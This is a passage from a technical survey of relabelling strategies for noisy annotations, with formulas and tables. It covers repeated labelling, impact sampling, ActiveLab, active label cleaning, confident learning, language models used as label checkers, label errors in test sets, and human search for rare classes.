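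Sheng and colleagues then asked which cases should get the extra labels. Choosing the cases with the most evenly split labels works badly. When annotators are right 60% of the time, three identical labels are wrong 23% of the time, but this rule never selects those cases for more labels. A case with 600 positive and 400 negative labels is almost certainly positive, but the rule ranks it as very uncertain. As a result, most of the extra labels go to a few cases.

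Their alternative takes the number of labels into account. It starts from the assumption that every share of positive labels between 0 and 1 is equally likely, updates this with the labels received, and calculates the probability that the current majority is on the wrong side of 50%:

| Labels received | Label uncertainty |
|---|---|
| 2 positive, 1 negative | 31% |
| 3 positive | 6% |
| 600 positive, 400 negative | Almost zero |

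A second score measures the uncertainty in the predictions of a set of ten models for the case, and a third is the geometric mean of the other two. In the test, every case started with three labels, and the rules could only choose cases to relabel. Annotators were 60% accurate. The table gives the model's accuracy, averaged over the whole run and all 12 datasets.

| Rule for extra labels | Average accuracy |
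|---|---|
| Fewest labels first | 73.7% |
| Label uncertainty | 76.4% |
| Model uncertainty | 78.8% |
| Both combined | 79.5% |

The combined score beat uniform repetition on every dataset. Model uncertainty alone was best on three datasets but worse than uniform repetition on two. The annotators were very noisy, and their errors were independent and equally likely on every case, all of which favours repeated labels.

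### Model, annotators and budget

In *To Re(label), or Not To Re(label)*, Lin, Mausam and Weld (2014) report that three factors affect whether relabelling is worthwhile. They compared single labels with majority votes of up to three, five or seven labels, and stopped collecting votes once one answer had a majority. They chose cases at random rather than by active learning.

The first factor is how flexible the model is. Suppose the model must learn who counts as a senior citizen from people's ages. A model that can only set one age limit will set it about right even if many labels are wrong, whereas one that can divide the ages into any number of groups may create a group for each wrong label. Lin and colleagues measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that a model can divide into two classes in every possible way. For a model that separates classes with a straight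 line or plane, this is the number of features plus one.

In simulations with 50 features, 500 labels and annotators who were right 75% of the time, two linear models did best when each case was labelled only once. More flexible models, such as decision trees, random forests and nearest-neighbour classifiers, did better with relabelling.

The second factor is the annotators' accuracy. Perfect annotators leave nothing to correct, and when annotators are right close to 50% of the time, adding votes improves the labels very slowly, as the 55% column in the first table shows. A vote of three raises label accuracy most when each annotator is right 79% of the time. Relabelling helped the trained decision trees most when annotators were right about 65–75% of the time.

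The third factor is the budget. Relabelling was better for small budgets, but labelling each case once became better at about 4,000 labels when the labels were 55% accurate, and at about 60,000 when they were 75% accurate. With enough cases, a model can average out independent errors by itself, and each vote then uses labels that could have covered new cases.

This seems to conflict with Sheng and colleagues, who found that repeated labelling is worthwhile once the learning curve has flattened, which usually happens after many labels. But with noisy labels, the curve can flatten early and leave room for cleaner labels to help, or it can keep rising for a long time. A team therefore can't decide from the number of labels alone. It would need to compare how much accuracy it would gain by using the next hundred labels on old cases or on new ones.

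Lin and colleagues also tested a linear model on 12 real datasets with simulated annotators. When the annotators were 55% accurate, relabelling helped only on the five datasets with 100 or more features.

Repeated labels can also show which annotators are reliable. *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data* (2017) presents a method that estimates reliability without them by comparing each annotator's answers with the model's predictions. With this method and a fixed budget, labelling as many cases as possible once each gave the lowest error, including on ImageNet. An older method that estimates reliability from the labels alone sometimes did better with fewer cases and more labels on each.

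### Re-active learning

Labelling every case the same number of times uses as many labels on easy cases as on doubtful ones. Re-active learning, which Lin and colleagues introduced in 2016, instead involves choosing before each label whether to relabel an old case or label a new one. The obvious approach is to apply a standard selection rule to all cases, labelled or not.

Uncertainty sampling can get stuck in an endless loop if it is allowed to relabel old cases. It picks the cases the model is least sure about, which are near the model's decision boundary, and some of these may already have several matching labels. Another label on such a case usually leaves the majority unchanged. The training data then stay the same, so retraining produces the same model and the same case is picked again.

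Expected error reduction can get stuck too. One label can temporarily make a model worse, so the estimated error may rise after labelling any one new case. Adding another label to a case that already has many matching labels has an estimated effect of zero, which is better than an increase, so the method picks that case repeatedly.

One remedy is to choose cases by a weighted average of the model's uncertainty and the uncertainty of the labels. But a case without labels has the highest possible label uncertainty, and Lin and colleagues proved that the rule never relabels anything if label uncertainty gets enough weight. The best weight varied between problems and was hard to predict.

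Their main proposal, impact sampling, estimates how much one more label would change the model:

1. The program trains a model on the current labels.
2. For a candidate case, it trains one model as if the next label were positive and another as if it were negative.
3. It counts the share of predictions that each new model changes, on a sample of cases.
4. It combines the two shares into one score and requests a label for the case with the highest score.

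The simplest combination weights each share by the probability of that label:

Expected impact = P(positive) × share changed by a positive label + P(negative) × share changed by a negative label

As a case collects labels, another label becomes less likely to change the majority. The expected impact of relabelling it falls towards zero, so the rule picks other cases, which prevents the loop. With clean labels and a single boundary on a line, as in the blood-sample example, impact sampling picks the same cases as ordinary uncertainty sampling.

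Lin and colleagues made two changes to the score for labelled cases. First, they used the larger of the two shares instead of the average, because a model trained on noisy labels can be badly wrong about which label is likely. Second, they allowed for labels that have an effect only in combination. If a case has two positive labels, for example, it takes three negative labels to change the majority. The program therefore calculates the effect of changing the majority and divides it by the number of labels required. If the change in this example would alter 6% of predictions, the score is 2%.

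The main experiments used artificial data with two classes and 10 to 90 features. A linear model started with 50 labelled cases, the total budget was 1,000 labels, and 25% of the labels were wrong. On average across 250 datasets with 90 features, impact sampling clearly beat both expected error reduction and uncertainty sampling restricted to new cases. Results with 30 to 70 features were similar, but with 10 features all methods did about equally well.

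The evidence from human labels is more limited. Impact sampling was significantly better on 2,000 sentences, each labelled by ten crowd workers for whether it states where someone was born. Its lead on 3,937 galaxy images labelled by volunteers was too small to rule out chance.

Impact sampling is also slow. Choosing 1,000 sentences took more than seven hours, even though the program considered only seven candidates at a time, while uncertainty sampling took three and a half minutes. That is about 26 seconds per sentence for impact sampling, roughly as long as a person needs to label one. With a large neural network, two extra training runs per candidate would require far too much computation.

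### ActiveLab

Goh and Mueller (2023), in *ActiveLab*, describe a cheaper rule that needs no trial retraining. It treats the model and the annotators as voters and gives the next labels to the cases with the lowest scores. For a new case, the score is

(model weight × highest class probability + average annotator weight × 1/K) / sum of the weights

where K is the number of classes. For a labelled case, the rule first combines the votes into a consensus label. It then scores how strongly the model and the annotators support it:

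(model weight × P(consensus) + average annotator weight × 1/K + Σ annotator weight × support) / sum of the weights

An annotator who chose the consensus label gives that label support equal to the average rate at which annotators agree. If an annotator chose another class, the remainder is split equally among the classes they did not choose, including the consensus. The 1/K term lowers the score when there are few labels. Annotators get more weight if they agree more with others, and the model gets more weight if it matches the consensus more often. The model's probabilities for a case come from a copy of the model that was not trained on that case.

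The table applies the formula to six invented ads. The model gives each a 70% chance of being clickbait, annotators agree 85% of the time, and all weights are equal.

| Labels so far | Consensus | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.60 |
| One "clickbait" | Clickbait | 0.68 |
| One "benign" | Benign | 0.55 |
| Two "benign" | Benign | 0.63 |
| One of each | Clickbait | 0.55 |
| Five of each | Clickbait | 0.52 |

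The ad with one "benign" label gets a second label before the new ad gets its first, because the model disagrees with the annotator. If the second annotator also answers "benign", the score rises above 0.60 and the new ad comes first.

The last row shows a weakness in the rule. Goh and Mueller designed it to put less value on another label for a case on which many annotators disagree. With ten classes, the formula does place the new ad ahead of the ad with ten evenly split labels, but with two classes it gives the split ad the lowest score in the table, so the rule could keep selecting an ambiguous ad for more labels.

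Goh and Mueller tested ActiveLab on CIFAR-10H, a set of images with many human labels each, and on sensor readings from a robot that must choose between four directions. Simulated annotators labelled the robot data and were wrong 15% of the time. On both datasets, ActiveLab produced more accurate models than random selection, entropy and several other rules. Some of this advantage may come from how ActiveLab combines labels, since the other rules used majority votes.

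In a further test on the robot data, Goh and Mueller varied the noise and compared ActiveLab with entropy sampling without relabelling. ActiveLab did as well or better at every noise level. They conclude that relabelling appears vital when more than 20% of labels are wrong, and that this contradicts the 2014 results of Lin and colleagues. The two studies conflict less than that suggests, because Lin and colleagues relabelled every case by the same scheme, while ActiveLab picks out doubtful ones. The robot test also used a flexible tree-based model and at most a few thousand labels, and Lin and colleagues had also found relabelling useful under those conditions.

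Totakura and colleagues later tested ActiveLab on labels from their crowd workers. They compared eight methods on news articles, consumer complaints and film plots, and set a higher price for more accurate workers. The two methods that relabel tended to beat the two that try to pick the best worker for each case, but no method was best in every test. With the standard budget, ActiveLab was significantly better than random selection only on the complaints.

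Relabelling can help when annotators are often wrong. On the film plots, the workers were right only 56% of the time. In each round, random selection added about 20 plots, 11 of them with correct labels. The other relabelling method, Incremental, added four plots, three of them with correct labels, and produced a significantly better model. But cleaner labels do not explain all the results. On the news articles, only about a third of the labels that ActiveLab added were correct, yet it did about as well as Incremental. Training on the articles started with 500 correct labels, and further labels made little difference with any method.

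### Deep Active Re-Labeling

ActiveLab can divide the budget between old and new cases in any proportion. *Deep Active Re-Labeling* (Forhad and Shi, 2026) fixes the split in advance, at 80% for labelling new cases and 20% for rechecking old ones. Forhad and Shi designed the method for fields with so few experts that the same person may have to do both.

New cases are those with the smallest margins. To choose the rechecks, the program takes the network's representations of the labelled cases and trains a second classifier on them, which places its boundary as far as possible from both classes. It then calculates two scores. DEC is the distance from this boundary, and a low value is suspicious because wrong labels tend to lie close to it. INC measures how badly a label fits those of similar cases, and a high value is suspicious. The combined score is

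Recheck score = (1 − τ) × DEC + τ / INC

and the cases with the lowest scores go back to the annotator. The weight τ rises from 0.2 to 0.7 during training, so the rule first checks labels near the boundary and later those that do not fit their surroundings. A moving average over the rounds steadies the scores, and no case gets more than three rechecks.

Forhad and Shi tested the method on handwritten digits (MNIST), clothing (FashionMNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and medical images (PathMNIST). They used a program to make 30% of the labels wrong. The table compares the method with random rechecks late in training for the three datasets with published figures.

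| Dataset | Accuracy, random rechecks | Accuracy, selected rechecks | Wrong labels corrected, random | Wrong labels corrected, selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 88% | 95% | 11% | 39% |
| FashionMNIST | 69% | 74% | 10% | 20% |
| CIFAR-10 | 43% | 47% | 12% | 17% |

On MNIST, ActiveLab reached 91%. It also beat spending the whole budget on new images. Its lead over the other rules for rechecking labels on MNIST was minimal with 10% noise and clear with 50%.

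A harder test on MNIST used errors people might make, such as confusing 1 with 7. DFAL, another rule in the comparison, rechecks images whose predicted label would change if the image were altered slightly.

| Recheck rule | Round 25 | Round 35 | Round 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9% | 68.5% | 70.1% |
| Random | 58.4% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| DFAL | 62.8% | 83.4% | 80.9% |
| ActiveLab | 72.8% | 83.9% | 83.7% |
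| Deep Active Re-Labeling | 68.2% | 81.9% | 84.9% |

Every rule for rechecking old labels did better than no rechecking in these three rounds, which is the best evidence here for reserving part of the budget for rechecks. The evidence for this selection rule is weaker, since ActiveLab was ahead in rounds 25 and 35 and finished only 1.2 points behind. Some published figures are also hard to reconcile. Late in training on MNIST, ActiveLab reportedly identified 22% of the wrong labels but corrected 28%.

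The theoretical argument for the method does not hold. Forhad and Shi use the Poisson distribution, which describes how often rare, independent events occur:

P(k errors) = e^(−α) × α^k / k!

where α is the annotator's error rate. This probability falls quickly as k grows, and they conclude that repeated rechecks are guaranteed to reduce noise. But the formula gives the probability of seeing exactly k errors when the expected number is α. It does not give the probability that the final label is wrong after k answers, which depends on how the team combines them. The table shows the difference for an annotator who is wrong 30% of the time, on a question with two classes and with independent errors.

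| k | Poisson formula | All k answers wrong | Majority of k wrong | Latest answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22.2% | 30.0% | 30.0% | 30% |
| 3 | 0.3% | 2.7% | 21.6% | 30% |
| 5 | 0.002% | 0.2% | 16.3% | 30% |

The formula is already wrong for a single answer, where the error rate is 30% by definition. The last column is the relevant one if each new answer replaces the old one, as it seems to in this method, which takes no vote. Rechecking then helps only if the program finds the right cases. If a share w of the rechecked labels is wrong, replacing them changes the expected number of errors per recheck by

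w × (1 − α) − (1 − w) × α = w − α

The first term counts corrected errors and the second counts correct labels that the recheck makes wrong. At a noise rate of 30%, a rule that picks wrongly labelled cases half the time removes two errors per ten rechecks. Random rechecks have w = α, so on average they remove no errors, and their gain in the MNIST test must have another cause, such as chance or a detail of the simulation.

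Forhad and Shi also argue that asking one annotator repeatedly is equivalent to asking several whose average error rate is the same. This is true of the expected error in a single answer but not of several answers together, because an expert who misread a scan the first time may misread it the same way again. If 25% of an expert's answers are wrong because of a fixed misunderstanding and another 5% because of slips, rechecks by the same expert can remove only the slips, and accuracy cannot rise above 75%. The simulated annotator had no such fixed misunderstandings about individual images, so the experiments do not test the claim. Until someone tests it with real experts, a team that can afford a second expert has good reason to have that expert do the rechecks.

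## Finding the labels most likely to be wrong

Uncertainty scores don't use the recorded label, so they are a poor guide to which old cases an expert should recheck. Suppose a model gives an ad labeled "clickbait" a 95% chance of being benign. Either the label is wrong or the model is badly mistaken, and an expert may be able to tell which at a glance. Choosing old labels to recheck therefore requires finding cases where the model strongly disagrees with the label and estimating how much effort an expert would need to resolve the disagreement. The same comparison works for preference data, where a pair looks suspect if the reward model scores the recorded winner far below the loser.

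### Active label cleaning

Bernhardt, Castro and colleagues (2021), in *Active label cleaning for improved dataset quality under resource constraints*, put both considerations into one score:

Score = cross-entropy − entropy = −ln P(recorded label) − [−Σ P(class) × ln P(class)]

The cross-entropy is high when the model assigns the recorded label a low probability, and the entropy is high when it assigns the classes similar probabilities. The table gives the scores for four cases with two possible labels, using natural logarithms.

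| P(recorded label) | Cross-entropy | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3.00 | 0.20 | 2.80 |
| 45% | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.11 |
| 80% | 0.22 | 0.50 | −0.28 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0.06 | −0.05 |

The rule sends the 5% case to an expert first because it looks like a clear error. Uncertainty sampling would start with the 45% case, which here comes after the clear errors. Bernhardt and colleagues wanted correct labels at the end of the queue, but their formula puts the 80% case after the 99% one. In their ranking of photos, the bottom tenth includes images that people find ambiguous.

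The procedure has six steps:

1. The team trains a model, called the selector, on the noisy labels.
2. The selector predicts class probabilities for every labelled case, and the program calculates the scores.
3. The case with the highest score goes to an annotator, whose label counts as one more vote beside the old one.
4. If no class is ahead, further annotators label the same case until one is. The case then leaves the queue.
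5. After a set number of new labels, the team updates the selector with the corrected labels and recalculates the scores.
6. Steps 3 to 5 repeat until the budget is gone.

Confirming a correct label takes one new vote, and overturning a clear error takes two. A blurred photo that some people take for a cat and others for a dog or a deer can need more, so the score subtracts the entropy from the cross-entropy. If the selector gives the recorded label 5% and one other class 95%, the score is 2.80. If four other classes share the 95% equally, the cross-entropy is the same but the score drops to 1.48.

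With only two classes, the entropy term has almost no effect. A third vote always settles the case, so ambiguous cases need no more votes than clear errors. The score simplifies to (1 − q) × ln[(1 − q)/q], where q is the probability the selector assigns to the recorded label, and it falls steadily until q reaches about 78%. All labels with q below 50%, meaning those that are probably wrong according to the selector, therefore come in the same order with or without the entropy term. Consistent with this, Bernhardt and colleagues found that the term had so little effect on chest X-rays with two classes that they left it out.

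They tested the method by simulation, drawing every new label from CIFAR-10H, in which about 51 people had labelled each image. The simulated annotators therefore made mistakes on the images that people find hard. In one experiment, 30% of the labels on 5,000 training images were wrong. Relabelling 32.7% of the images raised an ordinary network's accuracy from 64.1% to 68.4%, or to 70.9% with a better selector that had first learned from images without labels. Training on clean labels gave 73.6%, so the two selectors closed about 45% and 72% of the gap.

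There was no comparison run with random rechecks, so these accuracy figures do not show how much of the gain is due to the score. Changing the training method also helped more than relabelling did. A classifier that started from features learned without labels reached 78.7% accuracy when trained on the noisy labels and 80.3% after cleaning, close to the 80.7% it reached with clean labels.

The comparison with random rechecking measured how many labels were correct. On about 13,300 chest X-rays, 12.7% of the labels were wrong at the start, so a random recheck finds an error about one time in eight. The ordinary selector reached 90% correct labels with a third as many new labels as random rechecking. On CIFAR-10H with 15% noise, random rechecking needed 2.5 times as many new labels as the selector.

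Choosing the rechecks by BALD gave almost the same classifier accuracy, 68.3%, but corrected far fewer labels, because BALD favours cases on which possible models disagree, and many of those are already labelled correctly. A team that only wants a better classifier could use either score, but the cleaning score is clearly better if the team also needs clean labels, such as for a test set.

### Confident learning

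A ranked list does not tell a team where to stop. Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang (2019), in *Confident Learning*, estimate how many labels are wrong as well as which ones:

1. The team splits the data into four parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the other three.
2. For each class, the program calculates a threshold, the average probability of that class among the cases labelled with it.
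3. For each case, it finds the classes whose probabilities reach their thresholds and takes the most likely of them. If this differs from the recorded label, the case counts as a probable error.
4. It scales the counts to the size of each class. If 800 of 1,000 "benign" ads reach some threshold and 40 of those look like scams, it estimates that 50 of the 1,000 are scams.
5. It ranks the cases by P(recorded label) minus the highest probability of any other class, and flags the estimated number of errors from the bottom of the list.

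The separate thresholds matter most when the model is less confident about some classes than others. Suppose they are 90% for benign ads, 70% for clickbait and 40% for scams. For an ad labelled benign, the model predicts 50% benign, 5% clickbait and 45% scam. Benign is the most likely class, but only scam passes its threshold, so the method counts the ad as a scam mislabelled as benign. If the model instead predicts 55% benign, 35% clickbait and 10% scam, no class passes its threshold and the method leaves the ad out of its count.

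The method assumes that the risk of a wrong label depends only on the true class. Under this assumption, leopards may be mislabeled "jaguar" more often than "bathtub", but every leopard photo has the same risk of each error. Real annotators, however, make more mistakes on blurred or unusual photos.

Confident learning works well on artificial errors that satisfy this assumption. When 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels were wrong, 67–70% of the labels that the standard version flagged were indeed wrong, and it found 86–88% of all errors. Natural errors are harder to find. Northcutt and colleagues checked 500 flagged ImageNet photos and found a problem with 58%, including photos that fit two classes. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that the labels confident learning flagged on CIFAR-10 did not match the errors people recognise.

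In the largest check, *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021), Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller showed flagged cases from ten well-known test sets to five crowd workers each. They counted a label as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it. On average, the workers confirmed 51% of the flags, from 15% on MNIST, which has very few errors, to 90% on the sound collection AudioSet.

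Experts also reviewed a sample of ImageNet photos, including some without flags. They found problems with 41% of the flagged labels and 16% of the others. Since the method had flagged only 11% of the photos, these rates imply that it missed about three quarters of the problems. Many of the missed photos showed both the recorded object and another one. The method was better at finding plain mistakes, where the label had a single clear replacement. Experts found these in 17.7% of the flagged labels and 3.2% of the others. Flagging helps experts find more problems per photo reviewed, but many problems remain after they have checked every flagged photo.

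### When the model has learned the errors

Both methods are circular, because the model that checks the labels has learned from them. A flexible network can memorise a wrong label, predict it with high confidence and so give it a low score. Bernhardt and colleagues measured how often this happened on 10,000 CIFAR-10H images with 15% noise. The table shows how often each selector predicted the recorded label. The last two columns give the calculated results of flagging every label that differs from the prediction.

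| Selector | Correct labels predicted | Wrong labels predicted | Errors flagged, of 1,500 | Correct labels flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 92.4% | 45.5% | about 820 | about 650 |
| Co-teaching | 88.4% | 26.8% | about 1,100 | about 990 |
| Self-supervised features | 85.4% | 12.6% | about 1,310 | about 1,240 |

The ordinary network had learned almost half of the errors. The other two selectors find many more errors but also raise more false alarms. For all three, a little over half of the flagged labels are in fact wrong.

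Co-teaching trains two networks at the same time. From every small group of training cases, each network picks those with the lowest loss, and the other network learns only from these. Cases with wrong labels tend to have a high loss early in training, before the networks memorise them, so this selection leaves most of them out. Because each network learns from the other's selection, it is less likely to keep reinforcing its own mistakes.

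Self-supervised learning trains a network on the images alone, so wrong labels cannot affect the features. A linear classifier then learns to predict the labels from these fixed features. It cannot adjust its boundary to fit single images, so it still classifies a mislabelled cat as a cat when many other cats are labelled correctly.

Held-out prediction, the first step of confident learning, is the easiest remedy to add to an existing project. A model cannot memorise a label that was not in its training data, but it can still learn a mistake that occurs throughout the data. Suppose annotators have labelled 80 of 100 near-identical scam ads as benign. Each part of the split then contains about the same mixture, so the model predicts "benign" for the held-out ads and the method flags the 20 correct labels as likely errors.

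Bernhardt and colleagues acknowledge that consistent errors may stay hidden, and that random rechecking can be better if most labels are wrong. The method began to perform worse when they made half of the labels systematically wrong, so that the correct label was no longer the most common one for animals such as cats and dogs.

An ensemble can share this weakness but can still be a practical way to find other errors. *Robust multi-label surgical tool classification in noisy endoscopic videos* used an ensemble trained on noisy labels to select 24,997 video frames with the highest loss for correction by hand.

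Updating the selector during cleaning helps most when the selector has learned many wrong labels. With 30% noise on CIFAR-10H and a budget of 4,500 new labels, cleaning with an ordinary network that was never updated left 91.3% of the labels correct. Updating the network after every 500 labels raised this to 93.2%. The self-supervised selector gained only 0.3 points from updating, from 94.9% to 95.2%.

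### Rare classes that look like errors

A high loss can also mean that the model has seen too few cases of a class. Khanal, Dai and colleagues (2024) found this in *Active Label Refinement for Robust Training of Imbalanced Medical Image Classification Tasks*, which used images of eight skin conditions with half the images mislabelled. Ordinary co-teaching accepted none of the correctly labelled images of dermatofibroma, a rare benign growth, as clean.

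Their remedy adds a second signal, the variance of gradients. For each image, the program measures how much each feature's effect on the score of the recorded class changes over several passes through the data. Images with little change are classed as clean even if their loss is high. The method then trains on all the images classed as clean. An expert relabels the rest in eight rounds, starting with those ranked highest by an active learning rule such as entropy or core-set selection.

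With the second signal, the method accepted about 10% of the correctly labelled dermatofibroma images, though this varied widely between runs. It accepted 57% and 37% of the correctly labelled images for two other rare conditions.

| Images | Training set | Wrong labels | Relabelled to match clean labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skin conditions | 17,731 | 40% | 3,152 (18%) |
| Skin conditions | 17,731 | 50% | 3,936 (22%) |
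| Tissue samples | 15,924 | 70% | 300 (2%) |
| Tissue samples | 15,924 | 80% | 400 (3%) |

Bernhardt and colleagues' method stopped improving in the same tests because it kept treating the same images as clean even after experts had corrected others. Khanal and colleagues had to adapt the method, which they note was not designed for rare classes or a single annotator.

The figures for the tissue samples look better than a real project should expect, because the program spread the errors evenly over the other eight classes. Even with 80% noise, an image kept its correct label 20% of the time and got each wrong label only 10% of the time. Errors that favour one wrong class would be much harder to detect. For the skin images with 40% noise, the best setting did not use the variance of gradients, so this row is not evidence for the new signal.

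### Language models as checkers

A language model that has never seen a dataset's labels avoids the circularity. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) used four different prompts to ask four language models whether one text was factually consistent with another, then averaged the probabilities. Whenever the result contradicted the recorded label, two of the researchers judged the case again without seeing either answer. They did this for 160 cases from each of four datasets.

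| Dataset | Labels disputed | Labels found wrong | Share of disputes that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNBM (summaries) | 39.4% | 16.9% | 43% |
| BEGIN (dialogue) | 34.4% | 21.2% | 62% |
| VitaminC (fact checking) | 17.5% | 8.1% | 46% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | 22.5% | 6.2% | 28% |

The share of disputed labels that were wrong rose with the models' confidence, and was more than two thirds when confidence was above 95%. Reversing every disputed label without expert review helps only if most of those labels are wrong, which was true of just one dataset in the table. Reversing only the labels that the models disputed with high confidence improved models trained on the data by up to 4%.

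The independence is not guaranteed. Nahum and colleagues point out that a language model would tend to repeat the errors in a public dataset it has memorised.

In *Fixing FOLIO and MALLS*, Brunello, Curaba and colleagues (2026) used a language model to check two datasets that translate English sentences into formal logic. Two reviewers trained in logic first checked 275 entries from one dataset and 100 from the other by hand, and found that 42.5% and 42% of the translations were wrong. The model, Gemma 4, then marked each translation "yes", "no" or "uncertain" and proposed a replacement for those marked "no" or "uncertain". A simulated reviewer went through the "uncertain" entries first, then the "no" entries, then the "yes" entries.

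Gemma marked about 3% of the correct FOLIO translations as wrong, and more than 97% of the entries it marked "yes" were correct. The data reached 90% accuracy after the reviewer checked about 20% of FOLIO or 5% of MALLS, compared with 76% when the reviewer checked the original entries in random order.

Gemma's own replacements, not just better targeting of the reviewer, must account for part of these gains. MALLS started at 58% correct, so a perfect review of 5% of its entries could raise it to 63% at most. The other 27 points must come from the replacements, as must at least 12 points on FOLIO. The simulated reviewer also made no mistakes and took no longer on ambiguous sentences, which made up 51% of MALLS, so this method can put uncertain cases first, while active label cleaning leaves them until later. Brunello and colleagues advise checking on a small sample that the model rarely rejects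 correct entries before relying on it for new data.

Another approach compares the results of many models on the same test. If the recorded answer to a question is wrong, strong models tend to be marked wrong on it, and their results on it don't match their results on other questions. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, ranked questions by this mismatch and had experts review the top 50 in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark with the highest share of faulty questions, 84% of the 50 were faulty. The method needs results from 60 to 80 models, ideally from at least ten organisations, and few teams have these for their own data.

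Truong and colleagues also had a language model review 100 maths questions before the experts did, and 98% of the questions it flagged were faulty. That figure can't be applied to wrong labels, because all but about two of the roughly 30 faulty questions had a problem with automatic grading, such as rejecting "$7.00" when the recorded answer was "$7".

A signal can have high precision and still miss many errors. *Auditing MCQA Benchmarks through Probability Landscapes* (2026) tested signals based on a model's answer probabilities on 373 multiple-choice questions, nine of which experts had found faulty. Each signal found two to four of the nine.

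On subjective questions, a disputed label may be another reasonable opinion. Chochlakis, Wu and colleagues (2025) studied labels for emotion and morality in *Humans Hallucinate Too*. They put a text and its label among the examples in a prompt, then asked the model to label the same text. The model could have copied the label, so when it gave a different one, they treated the original as doubtful.

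### Wrong labels in the test set

Wrong test labels usually lower a model's measured accuracy, but they do not always change which model looks best. If a share η of the labels is wrong, the errors are spread evenly over K classes and they are unrelated to the model's own mistakes, then

Measured accuracy = a × (1 − η) + (1 − a) × η / (K − 1)

where a is the true accuracy. With ten classes and 40% noise, a model that is right 73.3% of the time should score 45.2%, and that is what Bernhardt and colleagues measured. A better model still gets a higher score.

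The order can change when the errors depend on the image, because a model may have learned the same errors from its training data and then gets credit for repeating them. Bernhardt and colleagues compared two models under such conditions, again with 40% noise:

| Test labels | Co-teaching model | Self-supervised model |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | 69.9% | 65.8% |
| Noisy labels | 45.9% | 46.5% |
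| After relabelling 10% | 49.97% | 49.90% |
| After relabelling 20% | 55.9% | 55.3% |

A team comparing the two models on only the noisy test labels would choose the worse one. Relabelling 10% of the test set by active label cleaning made the models score equally, and relabelling 20% made the better model score higher. Of the first 10% of cases selected, 87% had been mislabelled. Bernhardt and colleagues recommend cleaning the test labels to an acceptable level before cleaning any training labels.

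Northcutt and colleagues estimated that, on average, at least 3.3% of the labels in ten widely used test sets were wrong. Correcting the ImageNet labels hardly changed the ranking of 34 models. But when the models were scored on only the mislabelled photos, using the corrected labels, the ranking nearly reversed. The large network NASNet fell from first place to 29th, and the small ResNet-18 rose from last to first. They calculated that ResNet-18 would overtake the larger ResNet-50 if the share of mislabelled photos in the test set rose from 2.9% to about 9%.

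The method for finding these photos probably exaggerates the reversal. Confident learning used predictions from a ResNet-50 network, and a photo entered this group only if people preferred another label to the original, usually the one ResNet-50 had predicted. Networks that resemble ResNet-50 therefore had an advantage on the corrected labels.

When models have similar scores, even a few label errors can change their ranking. Truong and colleagues cite GSM8K, where about 5% of the questions were faulty. DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from last before the benchmark was revised and second afterwards. In the study by Nahum and colleagues, GPT-4 moved from third to first of nine models on the corrected labels, while DeBERTa-v3, a smaller model trained on labels from the same datasets, fell from second to eighth. On FOLIO, the order stayed the same, but Gemma's lead over the next model grew from 2.5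 to 12.7 points.

These corrections also introduce bias. Nahum and colleagues' experts saw only the labels that the language models disputed, so any error the models shared with the original annotators stayed in the test and counted in the models' favour. Bernhardt and colleagues advise against using a model to choose which test labels to recheck and then comparing it with other models on that test. To estimate how many errors remain, a team can also have experts check a random sample of the undisputed labels, as Northcutt and colleagues did for ImageNet.

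## When experts pick the cases themselves

In the methods described so far, a program chooses the cases and the expert labels or rechecks them. Cases that the model gets wrong with high confidence may therefore never reach the expert. Google Research calls these confident errors "unknown unknowns" in *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*.

People can find these errors because they can look for cases without relying on the model's scores. An expert who knows a new slang term for a drug can search for posts that use it, whatever the model predicts for them. The work can be divided in three ways:

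| Arrangement | What the model does | What the expert does |
|---|---|---|
| Model-led selection | Scores the pool, so that a rule can pick cases | Labels them |
| Error review | Labels new cases | Looks for errors in the output and decides which cases to correct and add |
| Search or writing | At most, gives its prediction for a proposed case | Finds or writes new cases, often ones the model gets wrong |

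### Searching for a rare class

The blood samples from the first section show how much finding a single diseased case can help. Suppose only ten neighbouring samples out of 1,000 are diseased. Until one of the ten is labelled, every result is "healthy" and gives little indication of where to look next. The line contains 100 separate groups of ten, so it can take 100 labels to find a diseased sample. If an expert can point to one, two halving searches find both ends of the diseased group with at most 19 labels. *Search Improves Label for Active Learning* (Beygelzimer, Hsu and colleagues, 2016) showed that adding search to labelling can bring exponentially large improvements, depending on the problem.

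Attenberg and Provost (2009), in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, compared human search with active learning for keeping advertisements off objectionable web pages. Their 2010 paper, *Why label when you can search?*, addressed the same question. In some categories, only one page in 10,000 to one in 10 million is objectionable. The 2009 experiments used six text datasets with less extreme ratios, from one positive case per 20 negative ones to one per 200. A program simulated the human searcher by drawing half of each batch at random from the known positive cases and half from the negative ones.

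Simulated search improved the classifiers much faster than uncertainty sampling or a committee method designed for rare classes. On a set of newsgroup posts with about one science post per 80 others, uncertainty sampling did well at first and then stopped improving for a long time. Attenberg and Provost tracked how the model ranked every science post in the pool. It kept ranking some groups of them as unlikely to be about science, so uncertainty sampling did not select them until it had used up the less certain posts. In another dataset, they removed positive cases until only one case in 10,000 was positive. Neither random selection nor uncertainty sampling could then reliably find a single positive case in 10,000 labels.

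Search can also be worthwhile when it costs more than labelling. On the newsgroup posts, search and uncertainty sampling performed about equally well for the same total cost when finding a case cost eight times as much as labelling one. At that price, starting with search and switching to uncertainty sampling once the gains shrank worked better than either method alone. Attenberg and Provost report that crowd workers could in practice find several hundred rare pages, each at about twice the cost of labelling a page.

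The experiment's main weakness is that its simulated searcher drew from all positive cases with equal probability. A real person finds cases that they think to search for and that the search engine ranks highly. These may be especially informative, or they may all be obvious examples of the same few types, so the simulation could understate or overstate the benefit.

### Paying people to find confident errors

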